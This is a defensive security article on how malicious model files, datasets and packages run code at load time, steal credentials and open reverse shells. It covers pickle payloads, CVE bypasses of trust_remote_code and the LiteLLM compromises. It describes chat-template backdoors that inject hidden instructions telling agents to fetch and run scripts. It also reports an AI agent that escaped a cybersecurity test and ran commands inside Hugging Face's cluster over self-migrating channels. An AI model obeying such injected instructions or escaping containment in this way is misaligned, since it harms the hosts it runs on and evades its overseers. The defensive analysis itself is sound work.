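# What a compromised AI model can do once it is loaded: network access, data theft, privilege escalation and tampering with logs

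## How loading a model can run hidden code

A machine-learning model is a large collection of numbers, together with the files a computer needs to use them. Training one from scratch is expensive, so most people who build software on AI download a model that somebody else has trained. They usually get it from a hub, a public site for exchanging models and datasets, of which Hugging Face is the largest. Loading the model means reading its files into memory and preparing it to answer requests. With some file formats and settings, the loading program also executes code contained in the downloaded files. This makes loading closer to running an installer than to opening a document, which is how many users think of it.

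An artifact is anything a machine-learning system downloads and loads: a model file, its configuration, a dataset or a software package. Datasets are included because in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own processing machines (Zaban and Shani, 2026, *FaceHugger*). An artifact's payload is the hostile code it carries. Load-time execution means that loading an artifact runs code it carries, before the model has answered anything.

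That definition excludes some of what the press calls malicious models. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, published by the security firm HiddenLayer in May 2026, describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had more than 200,000 downloads. The malware was an ordinary trojan hosted on a model hub. It ran only if the user started one of the repository's scripts by hand, so a user who only loaded the model would not have been infected.

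### What a downloaded model contains

| Part | What it holds | Data or program |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Data, though some formats wrap them in instructions |
| Configuration | Settings such as the type and size of the model | Data, but the loader acts on it |
| Tokenizer | Rules for cutting text into the units the model reads | Mostly data |
| Chat template | Logic that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects | Program |
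| Python files | Custom code for unusual model designs | Program |

Some formats keep these parts in separate files. Others, such as GGUF, pack most of them into one file. GGUF is popular for running language models on one's own hardware. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that anyone who deploys such a file trusts every executable part of it along with the weights.

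The configuration is the part most likely to mislead, because loading it can lead to code running even though the file contains only names and values and cannot itself run. A value may name a Python class, a file or another repository, which the loader may then fetch. Whether code runs at that point depends on the loader's code.

### Pickle

Most machine-learning software uses Python, which has a built-in way of saving objects to disk called pickle. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in about 45% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

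A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. An interpreter inside Python, the Pickle Machine, carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. To rebuild the list [1, "2"], it puts an empty list on the stack, then the 1, then the "2", moves both values into the list, and returns the item on top of the stack, which is now the finished list.

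Some objects are awkward to write down like this. A tensor, the array that holds a model's weights, may have to read its numbers from a second file. Pickle therefore lets a programmer store a function and its arguments in place of the object, on the understanding that calling the function will bring the object back. Here is how that works with `len`, a harmless Python function that counts the characters in a piece of text:

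1. One instruction gives the name of the function, `len`, and the module it belongs to. The Pickle Machine imports the module and puts the function on the stack.
2. Further instructions put the argument on the stack, say the word "model".
3. A call instruction takes both off the stack, runs `len("model")` and leaves the answer, 5.
4. A stop instruction hands the 5 to the program that loaded the file.

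The loading machine performed that calculation because the file contained a call. The pickle format doesn't limit the first step to harmless functions, so an instruction can also name Python functions that start other programs, read files or open network connections.

*Never a dill moment*, a 2021 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains why the pickle format is less safe than it looks. The Pickle Machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but it can do damage through the Python functions it can reach. In some cases it doesn't even need the call instruction, because importing a Python module runs the code in that module. As a harmless demonstration, the post inserts into a pickled list a call that prints a greeting. When the file was loaded, the greeting appeared and the list came back intact. A payload can therefore run and still leave the user with a model that works normally.

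This is a known risk rather than an overlooked bug. Python's own documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust", and according to Kellas and colleagues, security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Restricted loaders, which permit only a short list of functions, and safetensors, a format that holds only weights, prevent hidden code from running this way when people use them.

### Custom code, templates and packages

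A model with a new design may need code that the standard libraries lack. Its author then puts Python files beside the weights and uses the configuration to specify which file to import. Hugging Face's two main loading libraries, transformers (chiefly for language models) and diffusers (for generating images, video and audio), restrict this custom code with a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. When a repository requires custom code and the setting is off, the loader is supposed to stop with an error that includes the file's name and suggests inspecting it. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the file can run and do anything Python can do.

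A fake model from 24 November 2026 used this route and two more at once. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security firm JFrog, reports that the repository posed as a tuned version of a small Llama model and held a credential stealer where the weights should have been. Each copy of the payload ran into a different obstacle:

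- The custom Python files needed a user who had switched `trust_remote_code` on. For that user they ran before the loader read any weights.
- Two pickle files carried the same code. PyTorch, the main library for building models, blocks them by default from version 2.6.
- The chat template tried to break out of the engine that renders it. The transformers library renders templates in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program inside it can reach, and this stops the attempt. Servers that use the plain engine have no such protection.

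Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so scanners had no pickle file to examine, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The only victim JFrog found was the machine where the attacker's own AI agent had tested the payload.

Chat templates can also run hidden code, although people rarely think of them as programs. Most use Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops, and are meant to produce only text. If a developer renders them with an unrestricted engine, a malicious template can use Jinja2 to access Python and run code on the host. Fogel and colleagues cite a case in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, whose maintainers patched it in 2024. Cyber Security News reports the same mistake in SGLang, a server program for language models, which rendered templates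 without a sandbox in its reranking function. This function sorts search results by relevance, and the code runs when a reranking request arrives, so it isn't strictly load-time execution. The difference is small for a defender, since a server that offers reranking will eventually get such a request.

Weights formats other than pickle can also contain code. Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript and HDF5 among those that permit executable metadata or function calls during loading. They also say that TensorFlow's SavedModel and the exchange format ONNX allow operations an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though they knew of no real attack that had done so. Almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face at the time were pickles.

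Loading a model usually means importing several software packages, which can also run hidden code. Python runs a package's top-level code when the package is imported. An installed package can also use a Python start-up mechanism to run code every time the interpreter starts, even if no program imports the package. The 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to many AI services, was an attack of this kind.

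### How the "no custom code" setting failed in 2026

During 2026 researchers published several flaws that let code from a model's repository run when the model is loaded, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. Many organisations rely on that setting to prevent this.

The flaw with the widest reach was CVE-2026-4372 (a CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue). It affected transformers from version 4.56.0 through the 5.2 series, on machines with the optional `kernels` package, which fetches fast routines for graphics processors from the hub. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, the loader copied every value from a downloaded configuration into its own internal settings. One of those settings could make the loader fetch and import a package from the hub, regardless of `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face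 removed that code path in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, about six months after introducing it.

It is hard to tell how many users this exposed. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of affected versions during the period. But download counts include every automated rebuild, and the flaw also required `kernels`, which had around 1.7 million downloads in the same months. The smaller figure is closer to the true number, though it leaves out copies included in ready-made system images. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads, which Pluto attributes to an inconspicuous line in the release notes. The trade press was late to cover the flaw, with Underhill (2026) reporting it on 5 June in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*.

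A second flaw in the same library came to light that week. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, places it in the transformers 5.2.0 code that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between two images. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241*, the software company's entry for the same flaw, configuration data from the untrusted repository could override the setting even when a user had explicitly chosen `False`.

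Zaban and Shani, of the security firm Zafran, found that the diffusers library checked for custom code while downloading a repository but imported the code in a later step. If the later step picked up code that the earlier one had missed, that code ran unchecked. They and an independent researcher found five variants, which the CVE catalogue groups under three numbers: CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513. The variants differ greatly in how practical they are to exploit. One required the repository to change in a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two steps, so an attacker could hope to catch only a fraction of downloaders. Others affected people who loaded a model from a folder on their own disk, where the library skipped the check entirely. This includes teams that download a model once and regard their local copy as the safer option.

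GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* confirms that code ran whether the user set `trust_remote_code=False` or kept the default. Hugging Face fixed the variants in diffusers 0.38.0, released around the start of May 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library imports the code. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library is downloaded roughly seven million times a month.

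Zaban and Shani also reported a weakness in transformers that affects only users who have granted `trust_remote_code`. In some loading paths, the library can fetch a newer version of the code than the one it found when it read the configuration. It prints a warning but still runs the new code. Granting `trust_remote_code` therefore means trusting a repository whose contents can change, unless the user pins a specific revision.

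These findings show that the control can fail, but they provide little evidence of harm. The record for CVE-2026-45804 at GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, lists exploitation only as a proof of concept, and the real-world attack that Pluto Security cites for comparison, the fake OpenAI repository from May, used none of these flaws. Still, the failures came from separate mistakes in two libraries, so it would be unwise to assume that all such mistakes have been found. More fundamentally, `trust_remote_code` is a check inside the same program that loads the model, and it does not restrict that program's access to files, credentials or the network. If the check fails, the code has all of that access.

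### Hostile weights

A model can be harmful without containing any code. An attacker who poisons the training data, fine-tunes the model or edits its parameters can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Research reviewed by Fogel and colleagues shows that such backdoors work reliably in language models. The result is a file of numbers that looks like any other. The host does the same arithmetic as it would for an uncompromised model, and the damage is in the output, such as a wrong answer or insecure code.

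A payload that executes at load time acts even if nobody sends the model a prompt, while a backdoor in the weights does nothing until someone sends the trigger. Converting a model to safetensors removes a pickle payload but leaves backdoored weights unchanged. Deleting the model removes a backdoor but does not undo anything a payload has already done to the machine.

Hostile code and hostile weights can occur together. Trail of Bits pointed out that code injected into a pickle could alter the model's weights as it loads, depending on the time of day or the name of the machine. Weights can also hide malware in the least significant digits of their values. Such malware is inert until another program extracts and runs it. The same is true of the programs that an attacker appended to GGUF files on Hugging Face in 2026.

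### A chat template that gives orders to an agent

The distinction is less clear when the model is part of an agent, a system that lets a model act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes real models from an account named "timdedid" whose chat templates check the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, add a forged system message that the user never sees. If the model is part of an agent that can use a command line, the forged message instructs it to download a script from the internet and run it. The template uses ordinary conditions to add this text and doesn't need to break out of its engine.

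The "timdedid" templates fall outside load-time execution because nothing happens when the model is loaded. The template is arguably hostile code, since it is a program that came with the model and runs on every request, but all it can do to the host is produce a string of text. The harmful part is an English sentence, which takes effect only if the model follows it and the agent has a tool that can carry it out. The effect resembles that of a backdoor in the weights, except that a defender can open the template and read it.

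Experiments by Fogel and colleagues show that the harm a compromised model can do depends heavily on the tools it is attached to. They put triggers into the templates of eighteen models and left the weights untouched. With no tools attached, the triggers affected only the text the models produced. Accuracy on simple factual questions fell from about 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present, and barely changed when it was absent. They then gave three small open models tools and ran them through AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With the trigger, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's goal in 69% of runs, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without it, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In a separate trial, they tested a shopping agent. In all four triggered runs, its first action on reaching the checkout page was to run a line of script that sent the test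 customer's card details to the researchers' server. The script ran through the agent's own browser tool and with the agent's own permissions.

Rendering templates in a sandbox stops attacks like the SGLang one, but not this one, because the template never attempts anything a sandbox forbids. Comparing the template with the original publisher's version can expose the insertion, although Fogel and colleagues concede that many organisations edit their templates for good reasons and would get many false alarms. Defenders can also limit what the agent may run, which works whatever the template contains.

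A hostile instruction can also bring in hostile code indirectly. In a 2026 conference talk listed by the web-security foundation OWASP (2026), a poisoned template made opencode, a coding agent, install an attacker-controlled package during a routine task, with the developer's privileges. The package is a separate artifact, and if its code runs when imported, that is load-time execution in the strict sense, even though the model file that led to it contained nothing a loader would have rejected.

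## What the loading program is already allowed to do

A program's authority is everything it may read, change or contact while it runs. On an ordinary computer, the operating system sets this by user account. If Alice starts Python, that Python process can open any file Alice can open and connect to any address her machine can reach. The system checks whose account the process belongs to, regardless of where the code came from or what it is for. A script that Alice runs to load an image model can therefore read her SSH keys, the files she uses to log in to other machines, even though its author never meant it to.

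Much of the harm a hostile artifact can do therefore needs no further break-in. The argument is short:

1. A payload runs as the program that loaded it.
2. That program can usually read credentials and private files, and can usually use the network.
3. So the payload can usually do these things too.

It is hard to dispute that a payload runs under the same account as the program that loads it. A function call in a pickle file happens inside the loading process, and any program the call starts inherits that account. The claim that loaders can usually read credentials depends on how people set up their machines, which varies.

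### Where programs find credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves a user's or program's identity to another system. Programs need credentials to do useful work, so the credentials have to be kept where a program can find them.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts. Developers use them to keep keys out of their source code. All code in the process, including code that arrived inside a downloaded file, can read all of them.

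Configuration files that hold credentials are kept in well-known places, mostly in the user's home directory. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) lists more than thirty such files and folders that one payload read. They include SSH keys, cloud and database logins, cryptocurrency wallets, and the user's command history, which often contains passwords.

Kubernetes gives each pod an identity, called a service account, and by default places a credential for that account, called a token, in a file at the same path in every container. Any code in the pod can present the token to the cluster's control interface, which then checks what the account is allowed to do. A new account has almost no rights, but administrators add them when a tool needs them, for instance to start other pods.

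The cloud metadata service is an internal address that a rented cloud machine can query for information about itself. If the owner has assigned the machine a role, the service also provides temporary credentials for that role, so the owner doesn't have to store permanent keys on the disk. The service identifies the machine, not the program making the request, so a payload can usually query it as easily as the legitimate software can. Amazon's newer version requires the caller to obtain a session token first. This defeats some attacks in which an outsider tricks a web server into fetching an address, but it doesn't stop code already running on the machine.

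### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

Developers can use LiteLLM as a library inside their own program or run it as a gateway, a server that relays all of an organisation's requests to AI models. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM.

The attack began with a different product, Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that somebody exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February to steal one of Trivy's credentials. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used some that still worked to plant a credential stealer in Trivy's automated scanning component. The scan still ran afterwards and produced its normal output.

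LiteLLM's build server ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version, so it used whatever version was current. The compromised scanner copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. The attackers could then use the token to upload releases directly. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so a user who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

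Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its payload was in the gateway module and ran when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with the same code and an extra `.pth` file. Python reads `.pth` files at start-up to learn where to look for modules, and it also executes any line that begins with an import statement. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) confirms that the payload now ran whenever any Python program started in an environment where the package was installed. Python's developers have discussed removing support for executable lines in `.pth` files, but legitimate software depends on it.

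Several layers of encoding hid the payload. Once running, it worked in three stages:

- It collected secrets. Trend Micro counts more than 50 categories, though the same analysis elsewhere speaks of over 15 types of credential, so the number depends on how finely one divides them. Besides reading files and environment variables, the payload queried the metadata service and used the Amazon credentials it found to request further secrets from Secrets Manager, Amazon's online vault. Keeping a secret off the machine gave no protection if the machine's role could fetch it.
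- It encrypted what it had found and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own.
- It tried to spread and to stay. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public disclosure, describes how the payload looked for a service-account token. If it found one, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and to start a privileged pod on each machine. A privileged pod runs with most of the usual container restrictions removed. These pods also had access to the host's disk, where they were to install a backdoor that would check regularly for new programs to run.

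Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, opened Cursor, an AI code editor, which automatically started a plug-in that depended on LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* recounts how the plug-in's launcher downloaded the newest version of LiteLLM, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. The payload, which no security product caught, began by starting a second Python process. Starting Python triggered the `.pth` file again, which started another process, and so on. McMahon's 48-gigabyte Mac froze with about 11,000 processes running.

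The bug was in the mechanism that distinguished 1.82.8 from 1.82.7. The attackers widened the payload's reach but also made the payload conspicuous. Trend Micro thinks it could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer figure is better because PyPI ran the quarantine, and its timeline puts the first user report at 1 hour and 19 minutes, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had already passed.

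PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM usually gets around 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 260,000 over that period. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the latest release. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000, several times the number of downloads. One download can serve many pipelines, but the summary doesn't define "affected".

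None of these figures counts thefts. Trend Micro confirmed that the payload collected credentials and sent them out, but found no confirmed case of it spreading through a cluster and no public report of anyone using the stolen credentials. Gilad (2026) adds in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breakdown* that the security firm Upwind saw malicious commands that listed secrets on build servers in several environments that day.

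### Which steps needed a flaw

A flaw here means a bug or configuration mistake that lets someone do what the system was supposed to forbid. Using an overly broad permission that an owner granted doesn't count, because the system is working as configured.

| Step | What it relied on | Flaw or granted right |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over Trivy | A misconfigured workflow, then credentials not yet replaced | Flaw |
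| Copying LiteLLM's publishing token | Environment variables open to every build step | Granted right |
| Uploading the releases | A valid token, though a stolen one | Granted right |
| Starting the payload | Normal importing, or Python's start-up files | Documented feature |
| Reading files and variables | The user's own permissions | Granted right |
| Fetching cloud secrets | The metadata service and the machine's role | Granted right |
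| Reading cluster secrets and creating privileged pods | The service-account token, if its rights sufficed | Granted right; no confirmed case |
| Writing a backdoor to the host's disk | Access through the privileged pod | New authority, gained by using a granted right |

The attackers exploited only one flaw, in someone else's product, weeks before any victim installed LiteLLM. The payload exploited no bugs on the victims' machines. Its last step counts as privilege escalation because it let a program inside a container write to the host's disk, which the program could not do before. But that step also used the cluster's controls as designed.

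LiteLLM is a package, not a model, but a compromised model file would have the same result. A payload in a pickle starts differently, but it then runs under the same account and can reach the same environment variables and metadata service.

### The same payload in four settings

The claim that the loading program can read credentials is almost entirely true on a laptop, because developers keep their credentials in their home directory, which the programs they run can open. Operating systems ask for consent to some actions, but the user may be unable to tell what caused the request. One of McMahon's few clues was a request for network access from Cursor, a program he had good reason to trust.

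On a shared notebook server, several people run Python on one machine through their browsers, and what a compromised model can read depends on how the accounts are set up. Some servers run everyone's work under one account, so a model loaded by one user can read all the other users' files. If each user has a separate account, ordinary file permissions prevent this. The LiteLLM payload searched every home directory on the machine, and on a shared server the account setup would have determined whether it could read the private keys in them. Separate accounts don't protect what users share, such as a database password or the role assigned to the machine.

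Build servers compile, test and publish software, and they often hold more valuable credentials than any one developer does. LiteLLM's build server is the best documented example. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that all steps ran in one shared environment, with the permanent credentials for publishing releases stored in its environment variables. A scanner running there needed to read the source code, but it could also read the publishing credentials, which it had no use for.

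The administrator decides what a pod that serves a model is allowed to do. A server that only answers prompts has no reason to contact the cluster's control interface, so its token can have no rights or be absent. Gilad notes that the LiteLLM payload could create its privileged pods only if the token it found had sufficient permissions. It is not known how many of the affected pods had such a token. No spread has been confirmed, which is consistent with there having been few.

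A gateway is an exception among served programs because it has to hold credentials to work. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (Mozilla.ai, 2026) describes gateways as unusually valuable targets because they hold the keys to every AI provider an organisation uses. Mozilla.ai offers a competing product, but Trend Micro reaches the same conclusion, adding that the risk is lower where developers use LiteLLM as a library and supply a credential with each request.

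### What least privilege would have changed

Least privilege is the long-standing computer security principle that each program should get only the authority its task requires. Where administrators follow it, neither the loading program nor a payload can reach much. One could therefore object that the access described here exists only on badly run systems.

The objection is right about such a system, and the LiteLLM case supports it. If the scanner had run in an environment without the publishing token, it could not have copied the token, and the attackers would have needed another way to publish. Dholakia and Jaff drew the same lesson and planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments, and to replace permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. On the victims' systems, a service account without the right to read secrets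 or create pods would have stopped the payload's attempt to take over the cluster. A narrower cloud role would have reduced what the payload could fetch from Amazon's vault.

But the maintainers of LiteLLM and Trivy's workflow had not followed the principle, though both projects are widely used and their maintainers had reason to care. The principle is also hard to apply on laptops, because developers need the credentials and the programs they use run under their own accounts. FutureSearch dealt with this by moving the plug-in's server off users' machines. A gateway, however, needs its provider keys to work. An organisation can limit what each key may do or how long it lasts, but a payload inside the gateway will still find keys that work.

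Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped in March for a different reason. Its builders had pinned the versions of its components, which keeps out a new hostile release but does not limit what one can do once installed.

### The second compromise, in October

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0. LiteLLM acknowledges that this time the project's own pipeline built and signed the release. Official container images also contained it. The payload again ran every time Python started. According to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*, it also stole the provider keys that LiteLLM stores. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that it took these keys from the gateway's database and, on cloud machines, requested the role's credentials from the metadata service.

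The evidence that somebody used the stolen credentials is stronger for the October attack than for the March one. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports findings by the cloud security firm Wiz, which put downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by then. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

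The October attack also shows how one credential with too much authority can undo restrictions elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. In May an employee accidentally published a file containing the tool's master key. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, and on 10 October the attacker used it to get in. The tool needed permission to propose changes, but its token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.

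By then LiteLLM had adopted PyPI's short-lived publishing credentials, which Mozilla.ai had recommended in March as a way to eliminate this kind of attack. The attacker didn't need to steal a publishing credential, because the pipeline would publish any code it was given to build. Releases normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang concedes that the strict rule might not have helped, because the owner's token was enough to switch it off.

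## Unauthorised network access

Unauthorised network access is any network contact that loading the model does not require. The loading program needs the network only to fetch files from a hub, and not at all if the files are already on the disk. Most machines nevertheless let the program, and therefore any payload it runs, contact any address the machine can reach. The operating system usually permits this contact, so "unauthorised" here means that the machine's owner would not have agreed to it.

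Malicious code can connect outward to a server or account that the attacker controls, or inward to services on the victim's own network, such as the cloud metadata service, the cluster's control interface or a database. The LiteLLM payload of March 2026 did both, according to an advisory on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists.

Whether contact is unauthorised depends on more than its destination. A loader has to download from its hub, for example, but it doesn't need to upload anything there. Unauthorised access can also occur without exfiltration, which requires data to leave. A payload can hold a connection open for a day without sending anything of value.

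### Three forms of command channel

Some payloads need no instructions because their code already specifies everything they will do. Others use a command channel, which lets the attacker decide what to do after learning which machine the payload has reached.

The most direct form is a reverse shell. A shell is a program that runs typed commands. To work on a remote machine, an administrator normally connects to it from their own computer. MITRE's *Reverse Shell*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes an attack in which the victim's machine instead connects to the attacker's. The payload starts a shell and ties its input and output to that connection, so whatever the attacker types runs on the victim's machine with the permissions of the program that loaded the model. The attacker sees the results at once, but needs a server that is listening when the payload tries to connect.

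With polling, the payload checks a server at intervals for new instructions. According to Gilad, the LiteLLM backdoor waited five minutes after its first start, probably to avoid attention during installation, and then checked one web address about every 50 minutes. If the address returned a link it had not returned before, the backdoor downloaded and ran the program at that link. Polling is slower than a reverse shell, but each contact is short and resembles an ordinary web request.

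An attacker can also post commands on an unrelated public site. The script in the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 read its command from a public paste service, where anyone can post text. As HiddenLayer points out, the attackers could therefore change the payload without modifying the repository. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a "dead drop resolver", after the spies' practice of leaving a message for a contact to collect without meeting. A payload that runs when a model is loaded could fetch its commands in the same way.

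In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an AI agent running on OpenAI models used public sites on a larger scale. It had escaped from a cybersecurity test and was apparently looking for the answers. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the agent ran commands inside the company's cluster, sent the output to datasets on the public hub, and read it from a machine elsewhere. Elastic, a security software company, adds that the agent also used paste sites and request-capture sites, which record any web request sent to them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the command channel "self-migrating", meaning that it moved from one service to another, so blocking one address would have done little to stop it.

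These forms overlap, since a payload that checks a paste site every hour is also polling. For a defender, the main distinction is who owns the destination. An organisation can block an attacker's own server without inconveniencing anyone, but blocking a public site may affect users with good reasons to visit it.

### Why blocking incoming connections is not enough

A firewall that filters only incoming traffic blocks connections opened from outside but admits replies to connections opened from inside, because otherwise nobody behind it could load a web page. In all three forms of command channel, the victim's machine opens the connection and the attacker's instructions arrive as the reply, so the firewall lets them in.

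Such a firewall does stop a bind shell, in which the victim's machine listens and the attacker connects to it. CyberDefenders' *Reverse Shell Attack* notes that a reverse shell also works from behind a router that shares one public address among many machines, where an outsider cannot connect directly. This largely explains why attackers prefer reverse shells. Another reason, according to the security firm Sysdig, is that most server firewalls do not explicitly filter outgoing connections.

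### Documented cases in models

In 2024 JFrog found a PyTorch model named baller423/goober2 that opened a reverse shell when a user loaded it. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* traces the address the shell connected to back to a South Korean research network. More copies soon appeared with different addresses, including star23/baller13, whose description told people not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers had made the models, but objected that researchers should not publish a working payload aimed at a real address. To find out what the models' makers wanted, JFrog set up an isolated decoy machine with fake credentials. The machine connected to the attacker's server but received no commands before the connection dropped a day later.

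The security firm ReversingLabs described two more models in February 2025, both with a reverse shell to a fixed address. In each, the pickle data broke off just after the payload, so the payload would run before the user saw a loading error. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless file, which wrote some text to the disk before the load failed. A model that fails to load may therefore still have run malicious code. The two models probably posed little danger, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the compression format they used. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the technique. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

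The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 was easier to load. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an account uploaded it on 27 March with a configuration imitating that of Qwen2, a family of Chinese language models, so that the transformers library would accept it. The supposed weights file was 10.2 kilobytes, tens of thousands of times too small for such a model. It opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon machine in Singapore, on a port (a numbered entry point for connections) that few ordinary services use. The uploader revised the repository twelve times in two days, apparently to adjust the payload. When the researchers reported it on 30 March, it had been downloaded 108 times and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

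*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a paper on monitoring models as they load, traces what this file did to a test machine. Immediately after reading the last 110 bytes of pickle data, the loading process started a shell. The trace runs through four processes and ends with a network call to the Singapore address. There is no public evidence of what the attacker did with any connection. Probably well under 108 machines were exposed, given automated downloads and PyTorch's default block on pickle payloads.

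*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model reported that May in the repository cgruzicka/test-lora-weights. Two files in the repository gathered environment variables and host details when loaded, then opened connections to four outside addresses on port 443. Encrypted web traffic uses the same port, so defenders should not rely on an unusual port to reveal unauthorised connections. The hub had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

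Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes models that installed remote-access trojans, programs that give an attacker lasting control of a machine. The files had the extension `.pth`, which PyTorch users often give to pickled weights. Two of them were only 495 bytes long, and when loaded, each fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. A third file downloaded its trojan from the same Hugging Face repository that held the models. That trojan was built with VShell, a tool designed for authorised security testing that can run commands and transfer files over an encrypted connection. It contacted its controller through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that gives a private server a public web address and hides its location.

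Reverse shells are still in use. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) found them among the payloads when it loaded models from the hub and observed their behaviour. But none of these accounts records an attacker giving commands to a real victim through a model's payload. They show that the payloads could open a channel and, in JFrog's case, that a server responded.

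### Egress control

Egress control limits the outgoing connections a machine may open. Its weakest form is a list of blocked addresses. The researchers who reported the fake Qwen2 model advise blocking its Singapore address, which is sensible for anyone who may have loaded that model but won't stop another malicious model that uses a different address. A stronger approach is to block all outgoing connections except the few that a program needs.

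Suppose a server loads models from one hub and has no other business on the network. The administrator can restrict it in stages:

1. Deny all outgoing connections by default. This stops every form of outward command channel, but also prevents the server from downloading models. It is a complete solution if another machine does the downloading.
2. Allow connections to the hub by name. The server can now fetch models, but a payload still can't reach the attacker's own server or a paste site.
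3. Send the permitted traffic through a logging proxy, an intermediate server that makes requests on the loader's behalf and records them. The firewall must block every other route, or a payload can simply bypass the proxy.

If the server had been allowed to connect only to the hub, the third of Rapid7's files would still have downloaded its trojan, because the trojan came from the hub. The trojan's connection to Cloudflare would have failed, leaving the attacker with a program running on the server but no way to control it.

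An attacker who uses the hub itself as the channel is harder to stop. In *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, Satou (April 2026) analysed a malicious JavaScript package's trojan, which regularly checked a Hugging Face repository for new versions of itself. To a firewall, such a check is a download from a permitted site. The fake Llama model of November 2026 uploaded stolen data to the hub. ThreatRoundup recommends letting loaders download from Hugging Face while blocking uploads at the proxy. Because traffic to the hub is encrypted, the proxy must decrypt it to tell downloads from uploads, so the administrator has to configure the loader to trust the proxy's certificate.

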